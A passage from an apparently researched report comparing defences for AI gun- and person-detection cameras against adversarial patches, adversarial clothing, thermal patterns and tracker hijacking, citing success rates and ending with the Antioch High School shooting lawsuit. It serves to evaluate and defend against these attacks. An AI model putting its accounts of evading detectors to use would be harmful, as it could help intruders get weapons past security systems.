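That attacker had computed the pattern on the detector alone. An adaptive attacker computes it on the compression step and the detector together, so that the pattern relies on features that survive compression. This is difficult because compression rounds numbers off. A small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to work out how to adjust the pixel. The researchers therefore compressed the picture normally when measuring the detector's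 errors, but treated compression as if it changed nothing when calculating how to adjust the pixels. This approximation works because a compressed picture is very similar to the original, and the attack reduced mAP to 18%.

The table gives mean average precision (mAP) for several defences in the same test. Local gradients smoothing (LGS) flattens only the areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Segment and Complete, the researchers' own method, finds the pattern and blacks it out.

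| Defence | No attack | Attacker ignores the defence | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| JPEG compression | 45.6% | 37.2% | 18.0% |
| Smoothing the whole picture | 46.0% | 38.1% | 17.5% |
| Local gradients smoothing | 42.7% | 35.2% | 15.9% |
| Segment and Complete | 49.0% | 45.0% | 44.0% |

All four defences looked useful against an attacker who ignored them. The adaptive attack removed 84% to 93% of the gain from compression and both kinds of smoothing, but only about 3% of the gain from Segment and Complete. A buyer couldn't have predicted this from the middle column alone, so the value of a defence is unknown until someone has attacked it adaptively. Compression and smoothing also lowered mAP on unattacked pictures by 3 to 6 points, which was roughly equal to or greater than their gain under the adaptive attack.

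An adaptive test can still overstate how well a defence works, because somebody may later find a stronger attack. The non-adaptive score is still useful, because it shows roughly what would happen if an intruder wore a pattern copied from an old paper, and an outsider may not know which defence a commercial product uses. But a supplier can't rely on that secrecy, particularly if the product uses published code.

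### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for weights that make a detector's average error small on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the error small even after an attacker has changed each picture in the most damaging way allowed:

minimise over *θ* the average, over *x*, of [ the maximum over *δ* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ]

*θ* stands for the detector's weights, *x* is a training picture, *y* is the list of correct boxes and labels, and *δ* is the attacker's change to the pixels. *f* is the detector's output, and *L* measures its error. The maximum inside the brackets represents the attack, and the minimum outside represents the training. For a patch attack, a mask confines *δ* to a small region, where the change can be large.

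Suppose one set of weights gives an error of 1 on clean pictures and 9 on attacked ones, while another gives 2 and 4. Ordinary training would favour the first set. Adversarial training on attacked pictures would favour the second, which is why it can reduce accuracy on clean pictures.

The inner maximum is expensive to compute, because the program has to attack every picture again as the weights change, and a picture of a crowd needs a patch for each person. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, describe a cheaper version that combines small patches with very weak changes to the whole image. For each picture, it works as follows:

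1. The program gives each labelled object a 50% chance of receiving a square patch. The side of the square is 28% of the diagonal of the object's box, or about 89 pixels for a person 300 pixels tall and 100 wide. The position varies at random, because a detector could otherwise learn to use the patch as a clue to where the box lies.
2. It divides the square into 64 smaller ones and keeps the 32 where changes to the pixels affect the detector's error most.
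3. It changes pixels in those 32 squares by up to 64 brightness levels out of 255, and pixels everywhere in the image by up to 4 levels, which people can barely see.
4. It uses one gradient calculation to update both the attack and the detector's weights, then repeats the process with the updated attack.

The weak changes are meant to counter adversarial clothing, which covers far more of a person than a patch does. When Li and colleagues trained on larger patches instead, doubling the side of the square in a version with 16 sub-squares, AP against a clothing texture fell from 51% to 25%. They suspect that large patches destroy too much of the object for the detector to learn from. A weak change can cover the whole image and still leave every object recognisable.

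The test used a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO and measured how well it found people under three attacks: Thys and colleagues' 2019 cardboard pattern, Hu and colleagues' 2022 texture, and the AdvCaT camouflage clothing. None of these was used in training, and the attacker computed each pattern against the hardened detector itself. The table gives average precision (AP).

| Training | No attack | Cardboard pattern | Clothing texture | Camouflage clothing |
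|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Weak whole-image changes only | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

The "no attack" column shows results on the INRIA photographs, which the team also used to test the cardboard pattern. To test the clothing, they placed a computer-generated person in front of photographed backgrounds. Without adversarial clothes, AP on those pictures was 86.4% for the ordinary detector and 92.5% for the hardened one.

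The combination works better than either part alone. A detector trained only on square patches scored 35% against the cardboard pattern and under 2% against both kinds of clothing, no real improvement on ordinary training. Adding the weak changes raised these scores to 73%, 25% and 20%. The rest of the improvement, including most of the gain against clothing, came from choosing the most sensitive sub-squares.

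Patches are even less effective when the attacker lacks the hardened detector's weights, as most outsiders would. Two kinds of patch computed on the ordinary Faster R-CNN reduced that detector's AP to 32% and 54%, but left the hardened detector's AP at 91% and 86%.

Training took 44 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 34 hours for the method that used only weak whole-image changes. Since only the weights differ, the finished detector should run as fast as before. Accuracy on clean INRIA photographs fell by less than one percentage point. Li and colleagues trained the detector on 80 classes but report clean scores only for people, so the loss of accuracy for other objects is unclear.

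PBCAT's protection varied with the type of detector. With PBCAT, DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, had an AP of only 17% against the clothing texture, and FCOS had an AP of 26% against the camouflage clothing. Against the cardboard pattern, PBCAT raised FCOS's AP only from 54% to 58%. The version trained on weak changes alone fell to 30%, well below the detector with no defence.

Li and colleagues did not test PBCAT on the widely used YOLO family. The method starts from a feature-extracting network that has already gone through adversarial training on a very large image collection. Such networks exist for standard designs like ResNet-50, but not for the custom ones inside YOLO models. They expect PBCAT to work on YOLO as well, but to find out, a supplier would have to do this computationally demanding initial training itself.

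The physical evidence consists of four videos from the designers of the two kinds of clothing. The hardened detector found the wearers "in most frames", but the paper gives no count. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are enough because printed patterns usually work less well than digital ones. Their argument is reasonable for a given pattern at a given distance, but the videos don't show how a hardened detector performs on small, distant figures seen from a station ceiling. There is also little reason to expect this training to help against staged items such as replica guns, which work by resembling the real object.

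### Finding the pattern and removing it

Segment and Complete cleans the image before passing it to an unmodified detector. A second network, the segmenter, marks each pixel as part of a patch or not. Its developers first trained it on 55,000 attacked images. They then attacked the segmenter itself to find patterns it would fail to mark, and trained it on those.

An adaptive attacker may still get the segmenter to miss part of a patch, so the next step fills in the shape. Suppose the real patch is a square of 10,000 pixels, and the segmenter marks 8,500 of them plus 500 pixels outside it. The marked area differs from the true square by 2,000 pixels, or 20% of the patch. The program blacks out every possible square of that size that differs from the marked area by no more than a set limit, say 25%. The true square must be among them, so the whole patch is covered. This guarantee no longer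 holds if the attacker pushes the segmenter's error past the limit. Even when the patch is covered, the detector may still fail to find the person.

Most of the resistance to adaptive attacks came from the second round of training. mAP under the adaptive attack on COCO was 19% with a segmenter trained only on the 55,000 ready-made images, little better than the 14% with no defence. Training on attacks against the segmenter raised it to 41%, and filling in the shape raised it to 44%. The defence did not lower mAP on clean pictures, but it adds another network that must run on every frame.

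The team also tested the defence on photographs of printed patterns from the APRICOT collection, giving one of the few defence results for false-threat attacks. With the defence, the detector reported the attacker's chosen object in 3 of the 138 photographs (2.17%), down from 11 (7.97%). The segmenter had trained on other patterns from the same collection, which probably helped. An adversarially trained detector did slightly worse than the undefended one in this test.

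Jedi, a defence from 2023, needs no examples of patches. It looks for areas with high entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of pixels in a small window that have a particular value, and the sum runs over all the values present. In a window of 16 pixels, a uniform grey has an entropy of 0 bits. Half black and half white gives 1 bit, and 16 different values give 4 bits. Computed patterns tend to score high because the attacker uses so much of the available range of colour.

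Jedi slides such a window across the picture and keeps the areas whose entropy is above a threshold. An autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input, then turns these scattered areas into a complete patch shape. Jedi fills the shape with plausible content, a step called inpainting, and passes the repaired picture to the detector. *SpaNN* (2025) describes a variant that sets the threshold from the entropy of clean images and raises an alert if the repair changes the model's output. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), Jedi found 90% of patches on average across several benchmarks and reversed up to 94% of successful attacks.

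An attacker can exploit the weakness of methods that look for odd texture by using a natural-looking pattern, such as those in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*. A patch that looks like a dog has smooth areas and ordinary edges, which make it more like the posters and printed shirts in any station. If the defender lowers the threshold to catch such a patch, the filter will also start to repair floral dresses and patterned suitcases, and may remove details the detector needs.

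Researchers disagree about how serious a problem natural-looking patches are for these defences. According to the survey, Jedi's designers say that even these patches have high entropy. *NAPGuard* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that earlier methods fail on such patches because they don't separate the features that make a patch effective from those that make it look natural. According to its supplement, NAPGuard's own patch detector is trained to bring out the features that make a patch effective, and it suppresses the natural-looking ones during use. The paper reports an average improvement of 60.24% in detecting natural-looking patches. This measures how well the method finds the patch, but an alarm also depends on the object detector then finding the person.

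Li and colleagues tested all three defences against adaptive attacks, using the same Faster R-CNN detector and the same pictures of people as for PBCAT. The table shows average precision (AP).

| Defence | No attack | Cardboard pattern | Clothing texture | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Segment and Complete | 96.2% | 57.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Jedi | 92.3% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
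| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 47.0% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

The three defences each recovered part of the loss against the cardboard pattern but were close to useless against clothing. Jedi did best against the cardboard pattern, although the paper's text ranks Segment and Complete first. Local gradients smoothing again did badly, leaving AP at 24% against the cardboard pattern, lower than with no defence.

A competitor ran these tests using the published versions of Segment and Complete and NAPGuard, without retraining them on clothing. A segmenter trained on printed clothes might find them more often. But removal works best when the pattern is small compared with the object it hides. If the pattern covers a person from neck to ankles, even a filter that finds it perfectly and blacks it out leaves only the head and feet for the detector to recognise.

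### Proofs that a small patch can't hide an object

A certified defence has a proof that no patch within stated limits can cause a stated error, whatever the patch's colours and however much the attacker knows. It therefore does not need testing against adaptive attacks within those limits. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) presented the first such defence against attacks that hide objects from detectors.

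DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that estimates whether each part of the picture contains an object. Each output of the second network depends on only a small window of pixels, so a patch can corrupt only the outputs whose windows it touches. With windows 33 pixels square that start 8 pixels apart, a patch 32 pixels square affects at most (32 + 33 − 1) / 8 = 8 positions in each direction. In a picture 416 pixels square, that is at most 64 of about 2,700 positions.

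A third component then compares the two results. If the second network detects an object where the detector has drawn no box, DetectorGuard raises an attack alert. If the detector draws a box where the second network detects nothing, the system accepts the box, because the second network often misses real objects. For certified objects, the proof guarantees that the system will either detect at least part of the object or raise an alert, but the proof doesn't cover false threats.

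DetectorGuard's false alerts are a drawback. In a later comparison, it raised them on 5.2% of clean pictures from VOC, a standard test collection with 20 object classes. At that rate, a camera checked once a second would produce about three false alerts a minute.

That comparison comes from *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022), which replaces the second network with a simpler method. *ObjectSeeker* hides part of the picture, runs an ordinary detector on the rest, and repeats this with enough different masks that at least one should hide the whole patch and leave some of the object visible.

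In a small example, a picture is 12 units wide and 12 high. A person stands in the middle, spanning 4.5 to 7.5 units from the left and 1 to 11 units from the top. A patch on the person's chest spans 5 to 7 units from the left and 3.5 to 5.5 from the top. ObjectSeeker draws three vertical and three horizontal lines, at 3, 6 and 9 units. For each line, it makes two copies of the picture, masking everything on one side of the line in the first and everything on the other side in the second, for 12 copies in all.

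| Part left visible | Patch visible? | Person visible? |
|---|---|---|
| Above the line at 3 | No | Head |
| Below the line at 6 | No | Hips and legs |
| Below the line at 9 | No | Lower legs |
| Left of the line at 3 | No | No |
| Right of the line at 9 | No | No |
| The other seven copies | At least partly | At least partly |

The attacker cannot influence the first five copies, because they contain none of the patch's pixels. If the detector recognises a person from the hips and legs in one of those copies, no pattern on the chest can prevent it. The program does not need to locate the patch, because it runs the detector on all 12 copies and collects the boxes.

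On an unattacked picture, this produces many boxes for the same person, so ObjectSeeker compares them with the boxes from the unmasked picture. It drops a box from a masked copy if more than 60% of its area lies inside an unmasked one, and it merges the remaining boxes that overlap heavily. The proof also covers an attacker who makes the detector draw a false box so that the good one is dropped. In the example, the box around the hips and legs covers half of the person. A false box must contain more than 60% of that box to replace it, so the system still reports a box covering more than 30% of the person.

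To certify an object, the researchers take a labelled test picture and check every possible position of a patch of a given size. They count the object as certified if, for every position, at least one patch-free copy yields a box that would survive the comparison. The table gives the share of objects certified against one square patch covering 1% of the picture. Both systems used the YOLOR detector, with thresholds at which it found 80% of VOC objects and 60% of COCO objects without an attack.

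| Position of the patch | DetectorGuard, VOC | ObjectSeeker, VOC | DetectorGuard, COCO | ObjectSeeker, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 33% | 62% | 14% | 45% |
| Close to the object | 25% | 50% | 8% | 32% |
| On the object | 12% | 22% | 3% | 18% |

Only the last row applies to a printed shirt. On VOC, ObjectSeeker guaranteed detection for roughly twice the share of objects that DetectorGuard did, but nearly four fifths had no guarantee. The proof fails for those objects, but an attacker can't necessarily hide them. The figures in the table don't require the class label to be correct. When ObjectSeeker has to guarantee the label as well, its share falls by about three percentage points.

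### What the proofs leave out

The certificate applies to labelled test pictures. In live video, nobody has marked where people are, so an operator can't learn from the system whether it is guaranteed to find a particular person. The percentages are a forecast for similar pictures, and those from a camera mounted high above a platform may be quite different.

The physical size of patch that the 1% limit covers depends on the patch's distance from the camera. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 1% is a square 144 pixels wide. Thys and colleagues' 40 cm card would exceed that if its holder were close enough to appear more than about 630 pixels tall. Further away, the card falls within the limit, but the person also appears smaller. In COCO, 47% of objects cover less than 1% of the picture, so a patch within the limit could hide many of them completely, and no defence could certify that they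 would be detected.

The main proof also assumes a single patch. Xiang and colleagues tried two patches of 0.5% each on 200 VOC pictures, using every pair of masks. The certified share for patches on the object was 5%, and even that figure comes from a small sample of the possible positions. A patterned jacket and trousers could exceed both the number and the size of patches that the proof allows. In the 12-unit example, if a suit reached from the neck at 2.5 units to the ankles, a patch-free view would show only the feet or part of the head, and would exist only if a line fell in the right place.

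A certified detection can also locate the object poorly. In the main results, any overlap with the object counts, so a box around the entire picture would qualify. That might be enough for a system that reports a person anywhere in a closed tunnel, but not for one that has to decide whether someone is on the platform or the track. The paper's stricter version, which requires a box to match the object well, certified 48% of VOC objects, but only against patches far from the object.

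ObjectSeeker's proof also does not cover false-threat attacks. The method might make them easier, because a sticker that produces a false gun detection in any one masked copy can add a box to the output. A higher threshold for masked copies, at least 0.8 in the VOC tests, should reduce that risk, but Xiang and colleagues did not measure it.

ObjectSeeker reduces ordinary accuracy only slightly. With labels guaranteed, YOLOR's AP on VOC fell from 94.3% to 92.9%. However, ObjectSeeker needs much more computing, because the standard version uses 30 lines in each direction and so runs the detector on 120 masked copies of every frame. DetectorGuard takes only about twice as long as an undefended detector. With eight graphics processors and other optimisations, ObjectSeeker reached 25 frames per second on VOC pictures. If the same equipment checked one frame per second from each of 25 cameras,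 Baltimore County's 7,000 school cameras would need about 2,240 graphics processors. The researchers suggest using the method on recorded video or selected frames.

The proof is stricter than necessary because it allows the attacker to set every pixel in the patch to any value. A real attacker has to print the pattern and depends on the lighting, so the detector would still find some uncertified objects whatever pattern the attacker printed.

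### People, bags and guns

The best results against clothing and the cardboard pattern are for detecting people. Li and colleagues also tested PBCAT on all 80 COCO classes, with a small computed patch on each object. Average AP under attack was 38%, compared with 18% for the undefended detector. COCO includes suitcases, backpacks and knives but not firearms, and the average doesn't show how the method did on any single class. The main scores for ObjectSeeker and for Segment and Complete are also averages over many classes. The X-Adv study tested retrained X-ray detectors directly on luggage, but against shaped metal objects instead of printed patterns.

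Detection of small weapons is likely to be harder to protect than detection of people. On the camera described earlier, a pistol 15 metres away is about 13 pixels wide, while the 1% patch in the certification tests would be 144 pixels wide. A patch that size placed over the pistol would cover it completely, so filtering the image or masking parts of it could not reveal the gun. A plain sheet of card would hide it just as well. These defences could still help when the pattern is beside the gun, such as on the carrier's jacket. A supplier that claims such protection should have tested its own gun detector with patterns placed beside the gun and computed against the defended version of the detector.

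## Second sensors, second cameras and tracking over time

Hardened detectors, filters and masks all work on one camera's image, so they can't recover anything the image doesn't show. A thermal camera, a depth sensor, another viewpoint or the preceding seconds of video can supply more evidence. How much this helps depends on whether the same spoof also fools the second check.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

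Suppose two sensors each miss 10% of intruders. If their errors are independent, both miss the same intruder in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of visits. If a single cause defeats both, such as a pillar that blocks both views, they can miss together in up to 10% of visits. For cases in between,

both miss = *m*₁*m*₂ + *r* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two miss rates and *r* is the correlation between the errors. With two rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.3, the sensors miss together in 3.7% of visits, nearly four times the figure for independent errors.

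The result also depends on the rule for raising an alarm. In the table, each sensor misses 10% of intruders and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless visits.

| Alarm when | Misses, independent errors | Misses, identical errors | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only sensor fires | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two fires | 1% | 10% | 2% | 1% |
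| Both of two fire | 19% | 10% | 0.01% | 1% |
| At least two of three fire | 2.8% | 10% | 0.03% | 1% |

An "either" rule, which raises an alarm when either of two sensors detects an intruder, cuts misses but nearly doubles false alarms. A "both" rule, which requires the two sensors to agree, almost eliminates false alarms but nearly doubles misses. Under an "either" rule, an intruder has to hide from both sensors, but someone who wants a false alarm needs to fool only one. A "both" rule reverses this. Adding a third sensor and requiring any two to agree reduces both kinds of error and forces either attacker to fool two sensors, but it needs more equipment.

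### Thermal cameras against printed colour

A thermal camera records the heat that surfaces give off. For a surface at absolute temperature *T*,

radiated power per square metre = *ε* × *σ* × *T*⁴

where *σ* is a physical constant and *ε*, the emissivity, is the surface's output as a share of a perfect emitter's. Clothing at 28 °C radiates about 14% more than a wall at 18 °C with the same emissivity, so the wearer stands out even in darkness. Red and blue ink on one shirt have nearly the same temperature and emissivity, so a printed pattern largely disappears from the thermal image. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdvDyn*, write that visible-light designs are therefore ineffective against thermal sensors.

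The physics is sound, but nobody seems to have published a count of how many people a thermal camera finds after a printed shirt has hidden them from an ordinary camera. Thermal cameras also have their own weaknesses. In this example, the contrast vanishes if the wall warms to 28 °C on a summer afternoon.

Thermal images should also help against some false threats, because a poster of a person is roughly the same temperature as the wall behind it. They would help less with a replica gun, since the replica and a real gun can both be at room temperature.

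Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest that some systems could treat disagreement between the two cameras as a warning sign, but they report no test of this. If each camera independently misses 10% of ordinary people, the two will disagree about 18% of them, causing false alarms. A usable warning would need much lower miss rates or a disagreement that lasts for many frames.

### Depth against flat pictures

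Two ordinary cameras side by side can measure distance, because a nearby object shifts more between their images than a distant one does:

shift in pixels = *F* × distance between the cameras ÷ distance to the object

With the earlier example camera (*F* = 960 pixels) and a second one 20 cm away, a person at 10 metres shifts by 19.2 pixels between the two images, and a wall one metre behind them shifts by 17.5. Every part of a poster of a person on that wall also shifts by 17.5 pixels, which shows that the poster is flat. At 30 metres, the person shifts by 6.4 pixels and the wall by 6.2, a difference that noise could easily hide.

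Knowing the distance also lets the software work out an object's size. It could then tell a small toy nearby from a pistol further away, even if both look equally wide to a single camera, but it couldn't tell a life-size replica from a real pistol by size.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this idea on security cameras. The nearest results come from self-driving cars, which often use LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) compares each detected object with the position that its earlier motion predicts. Its prototype ran 41 times a second and detected spoofed cars with a success rate of 98% and a recall of 91%. Those attacks faked the depth measurements, so a depth sensor can need a check of its own. The researchers left smaller objects for future work, and a handgun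 is far smaller than a car.

Stereo cameras can also fail without an attacker. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey of checks that run alongside a model, describes a check that catches stereo failures by comparing the route a robot plans from its cameras with the route it plans from another sensor.

### Other viewpoints

A second camera helps most when it films from a very different direction. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, report that their shirt works at viewing angles within 35 degrees. If that means 35 degrees to either side, the shirt works across an arc of 70 degrees, so two cameras at right angles to each other can't both be inside it, whichever way the wearer turns.

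Two cameras facing each other across a hall can't both film the front of the shirt, but a second pattern on the back could fool both at once. Cameras at right angles would avoid that problem, because when one films the front or back, the other films the wearer's side. Designs that cover the whole garment weaken this defence, since the 2022 clothing texture fooled detectors from several directions.

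These conclusions come from geometry and single-camera tests. No published trial seems to have counted how often a patterned shirt gets past two cameras with different views. Two cameras that run the same detector also have the same gaps in training, so a realistic replica gun may fool both.

Man, Muller and colleagues, in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, mention a system that combines views from several cameras to detect when someone has blinded one. They warn that the system is still vulnerable to attacks that feed a camera a misleading image instead of blinding it.

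### Tracking against brief errors

Tracking software can keep track of an object that the detector briefly misses. As *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) explains, a tracker deletes a track only after a set number of frames without a matching detection. If that limit is 25 frames and the camera runs at 25 frames per second, the detector can miss a person for almost a second without the tracker deleting the track.

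This helps against a spoof that works only part of the time. In the earlier example, a pattern hides its wearer in 80% of independent frames. Once a track exists, any given run of 25 frames has only a 0.4% chance of containing no detection, so the track usually survives. Starting a track is harder. If the software requires three detections in a row, the wearer goes untracked for about six seconds on average, and an alarm that requires five in a row takes about two and a half minutes.

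A confirmation rule that required any five detections among the last 25 frames would close much of this gap, with a 58% chance of being met in any given second. But it would also let through more false detections. If a false detection appears at random in 1% of frames, its chance of passing rises from 1 in 10 billion for a given run of five frames to about 1 in 220,000 for a given window of 25. Real errors come in runs, so a site would have to measure both rates on its own video.

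The survey of monitors describes a related check for flicker, which raises a warning when an object keeps appearing and disappearing in successive frames. This could catch a pattern that works only some of the time. Neither this check nor tracking can help if the pattern hides its wearer throughout the visit, because no track starts.

The clearest measured benefit of using time in a security system is still Dumitru and Spînu's fire and smoke test, which involved no attacker.

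### Patterns made for thermal cameras

Attackers can design patterns in heat as well as in colour. In *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022) made clothing that looks warm in some places and cool in others to a thermal camera. The pattern repeats across the fabric, like the visible texture from the same year, so it has an effect whichever side faces the camera.

In physical tests, the clothing lowered YOLOv3's average precision (AP) by 64.6%, compared with 28.3% for clothing with a random pattern of the same kind and 22.8% for plain insulating clothing. The computed arrangement therefore mattered, but blocking body heat alone achieved about a third of the effect. A team that tests a thermal camera should include both controls, since a thick coat may unintentionally cause some of the same misses.

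A fixed heat pattern can fail when its wearer moves to a different background. Chen and colleagues built a patch that switches patterns electrically by changing how strongly parts of its surface radiate heat, without changing their temperature. In digital tests, the attack succeeded 95.59% of the time and lowered the detector's average precision by 60.51%.

The physical patch succeeded 76.55% of the time on average across various angles and distances when its pattern stayed fixed, and up to 91.55% of the time in urban and wild settings when the pattern switched. The 15-point gap may exaggerate the benefit of switching because it compares an average with a maximum. Chen and colleagues designed the patch for military use, and it is much more elaborate than a printed shirt. Still, their results show that testing a thermal detector against one fixed pattern isn't enough.

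### One garment against both cameras

Other researchers have fooled visible and thermal detectors with the same object. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe how these attacks progressed from single patches that work on both to clothing that the wearer can activate. Long and colleagues' shirt, an example of the second type, looks like an ordinary black T-shirt until heating reveals a coloured pattern and creates a second pattern in the thermal image. A guard at the entrance would therefore see no unusual print if the wearer had not yet heated the shirt.

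The table shows the digital success rates of the visible and thermal patterns, measured on separate sets of pictures. The last two columns are calculated from these rates, assuming they would also apply to one person filmed by both cameras.

| Detector | Visible pattern | Thermal pattern | Both succeed, if independent | Both succeed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 54.4% | 85.4% | 46% | 54% |
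| YOLOv5 | 49.9% | 88.6% | 44% | 50% |
| Faster R-CNN | 46.8% | 83.3% | 39% | 47% |
| DETR | 38.4% | 80.2% | 31% | 38% |

Long and colleagues report a success rate above 80% in physical tests in places such as a lift, a shopping mall and a street, but this is weaker evidence than the digital figures. The rate is hard to reconcile with the table if it means evading both cameras at once, because the combined rate can't exceed the rate for the visible camera alone. It may be higher because they chose the ten patterns with the best digital results for the physical garments, and their own scenes may have been easier than the public photographs. They show the effects of distance and angle in example pictures and don't give counts.

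The shirt fooled both the visible-light and thermal detectors at up to 30 metres. Further away, the visible pattern became too small and blurred to work well, but the thermal pattern remained effective. At those distances, a system that needs only one detector to find the wearer would raise an alarm, but a system that needs both would not.

The 1% from the opening example doesn't apply to people who wear the shirt, even if the two detectors' errors are independent among them. The shirt raises both miss rates, so the combined rate for YOLOv3 becomes about 46%. Site-wide statistics would barely change. If one visitor in 1,000 wore such a shirt and the two sensors together missed 1% of everyone else, the overall miss rate would rise only from 1% to about 1.05%. Independence measured on ordinary visitors is therefore no evidence of independence under attack, which a team has to test with a spoof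 designed for both sensors.

### Attacks on tracked identities

Tracking also gives attackers a new target. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes tracker hijacking, in which errors in a few scattered frames cause a lasting tracking failure. This is possible because a tracker uses past positions to predict where an object will appear next.

Suppose a tracker matches a person to an existing track if the new box and the predicted one have an intersection over union of at least 0.3. The person's box is 40 pixels wide, and a spoof makes the detector draw it a little too far to the right for a few frames. The tracker registers this as movement and keeps shifting its prediction to the right. Once the prediction is 30 pixels off, two boxes of equal size have an intersection over union of 10 ÷ 70, or 0.14. Even if the detector has recovered by then, its correct box no longer matches the track,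 so the tracker starts a new track with a new number. The old track can continue without a person until its time limit runs out.

A system that reports anyone in a closed tunnel would still raise an alarm, since it needs only a detection box inside the tunnel. The failure matters more when the alarm depends on identity. An unattended-item detector that loses the link between a suitcase and its owner may report the bag as abandoned when it isn't, or assign it to a stranger. A timer that measures how long someone has waited near an entrance may restart.

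Dela Cruz and colleagues argue that tests of such systems should therefore measure whether each person keeps the correct identity, as well as whether the detector finds them. Their review gives no success rates for identity attacks on a working surveillance network.

### Checking whether a track fits its label

Man and colleagues built a check called PercepGuard to catch label changes in self-driving cars. It works because different kinds of object move differently and have differently shaped boxes. A pedestrian's box is usually tall and narrow, while a car's is wider and may cross the picture faster.

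The detector and tracker supply a class label and a series of boxes for each object. PercepGuard passes only the boxes' positions, heights and widths to a recurrent neural network, which updates an internal summary with each new box and estimates the object's class from the boxes' shape and movement. If the estimate differs from the detector's label after a minimum number of frames, PercepGuard raises an alarm. It doesn't use the pixels, so it doesn't need to recognise any particular kind of patch.

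Man and colleagues tested PercepGuard on real driving videos, using patches that made YOLOv3 label cars as people. It flagged more than 99% of the patches that were not designed to evade it. When an adaptive attacker also tried to change the boxes' shape and movement, the rate fell from 99% for the smallest patch to 86% for the largest, which could cover the back of most cars in the videos. PercepGuard also flagged about 5% of unattacked objects. At that rate, a station camera that 10,000 people walked past each day would raise about 500 false alarms a day.

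The researchers found that five frames were enough, which they equate to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second. But the driving videos had only five frames per second, so those frames covered nearly a second of movement. A camera with a higher frame rate might need more frames to capture the same amount of movement.

To make the check harder to evade, the researchers added the car's own speed and its speed relative to other objects. PercepGuard then flagged 99% of adaptive attacks on the camera. The researchers compare this with the earlier 86%, but the new test used simulated streets instead of the real videos, so the speed data may not explain the whole improvement. They also let the attacker falsify several sensors in perfect coordination, so their results show the effect of one cause corrupting several sources.

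| Sensors under the attacker's control | Attacks flagged | Objects mislabelled without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 99% | 0.6% |
| Camera and LiDAR | 98% | 1.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85% | 13% |
| All of these | 73% | 25% |

Adding LiDAR made little difference because the relative speed it measures can be partly inferred from the bounding boxes, which grow as an object approaches. The car's own speed helped more because the picture alone didn't supply it. A buyer can judge a second sensor the same way, by asking what it measures that the first one doesn't.

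In physical trials with patterns on a screen or from a projector, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks, though with so few trials the true miss rate could be as high as about 15%. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), by another team promoting its own defence, tested PercepGuard on 147 attacked sequences. It reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.781 for PercepGuard and 0.812 to 0.834 for the team's own method.

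PercepGuard performs far worse when an attack doesn't change the object's label. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), the attackers shifted the boxes slightly to mislead a car about where another vehicle was heading, and PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 scenes. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes an attack on cameras that automatically follow a target. PercepGuard flagged this attack 2.8% of the time on average, less often than it flags ordinary objects. These results don't contradict the original study, which was designed to detect label changes.

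In *VOGUES*, Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) check an object's component parts, for example whether a supposed person has a plausible, moving body. They report that adaptive attacks needed changes 30 times stronger than those in earlier work on tracking attacks. *PhySense*, by Yu, Li and colleagues, combines several kinds of consistency check, also for autonomous vehicles.

Station cameras would need their own version of these checks. With a fixed camera, the software needn't correct for the camera's speed. If a printed pattern made the detector label a walking passenger as a teddy bear, the error would be clear from the track. But movement is little help in telling a phone from a pistol, since both follow the hand that holds them. Lack of movement wouldn't expose a sticker that produces a "person" on a wall, because someone asleep on a bench doesn't move either. If a hiding attack removes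 the box altogether, there is no track to check.

### A gun outside the cameras' view

On 22 January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in the cafeteria within 17 seconds. He killed another student and then himself. There is no suggestion that he tried to fool the school's gun detection software, but the case is relevant because more analysis of the same video might not have helped.

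Omnilert, the supplier, maintains that the gunman never brandished the weapon in view of a camera running its software. Its chief executive, Dave Fraser, said the gun "was not visible" and that the software hadn't failed to recognise it, Futurism reports. The company told Undark that it has since advised schools to turn on detection for every eligible camera.

A student injured in the shooting has sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* reports that the complaint quotes a school district spokesman as saying the gunman "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read". That suggests the problem was range, whereas Omnilert's account suggests it was camera coverage. NDTV's *US School Shooting Survivor Sues AI Gun Detection Company* reports that the complaint alleges the company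 knew, or should have known, that camera placement, distance, angle, lighting and visibility could all cause failures.

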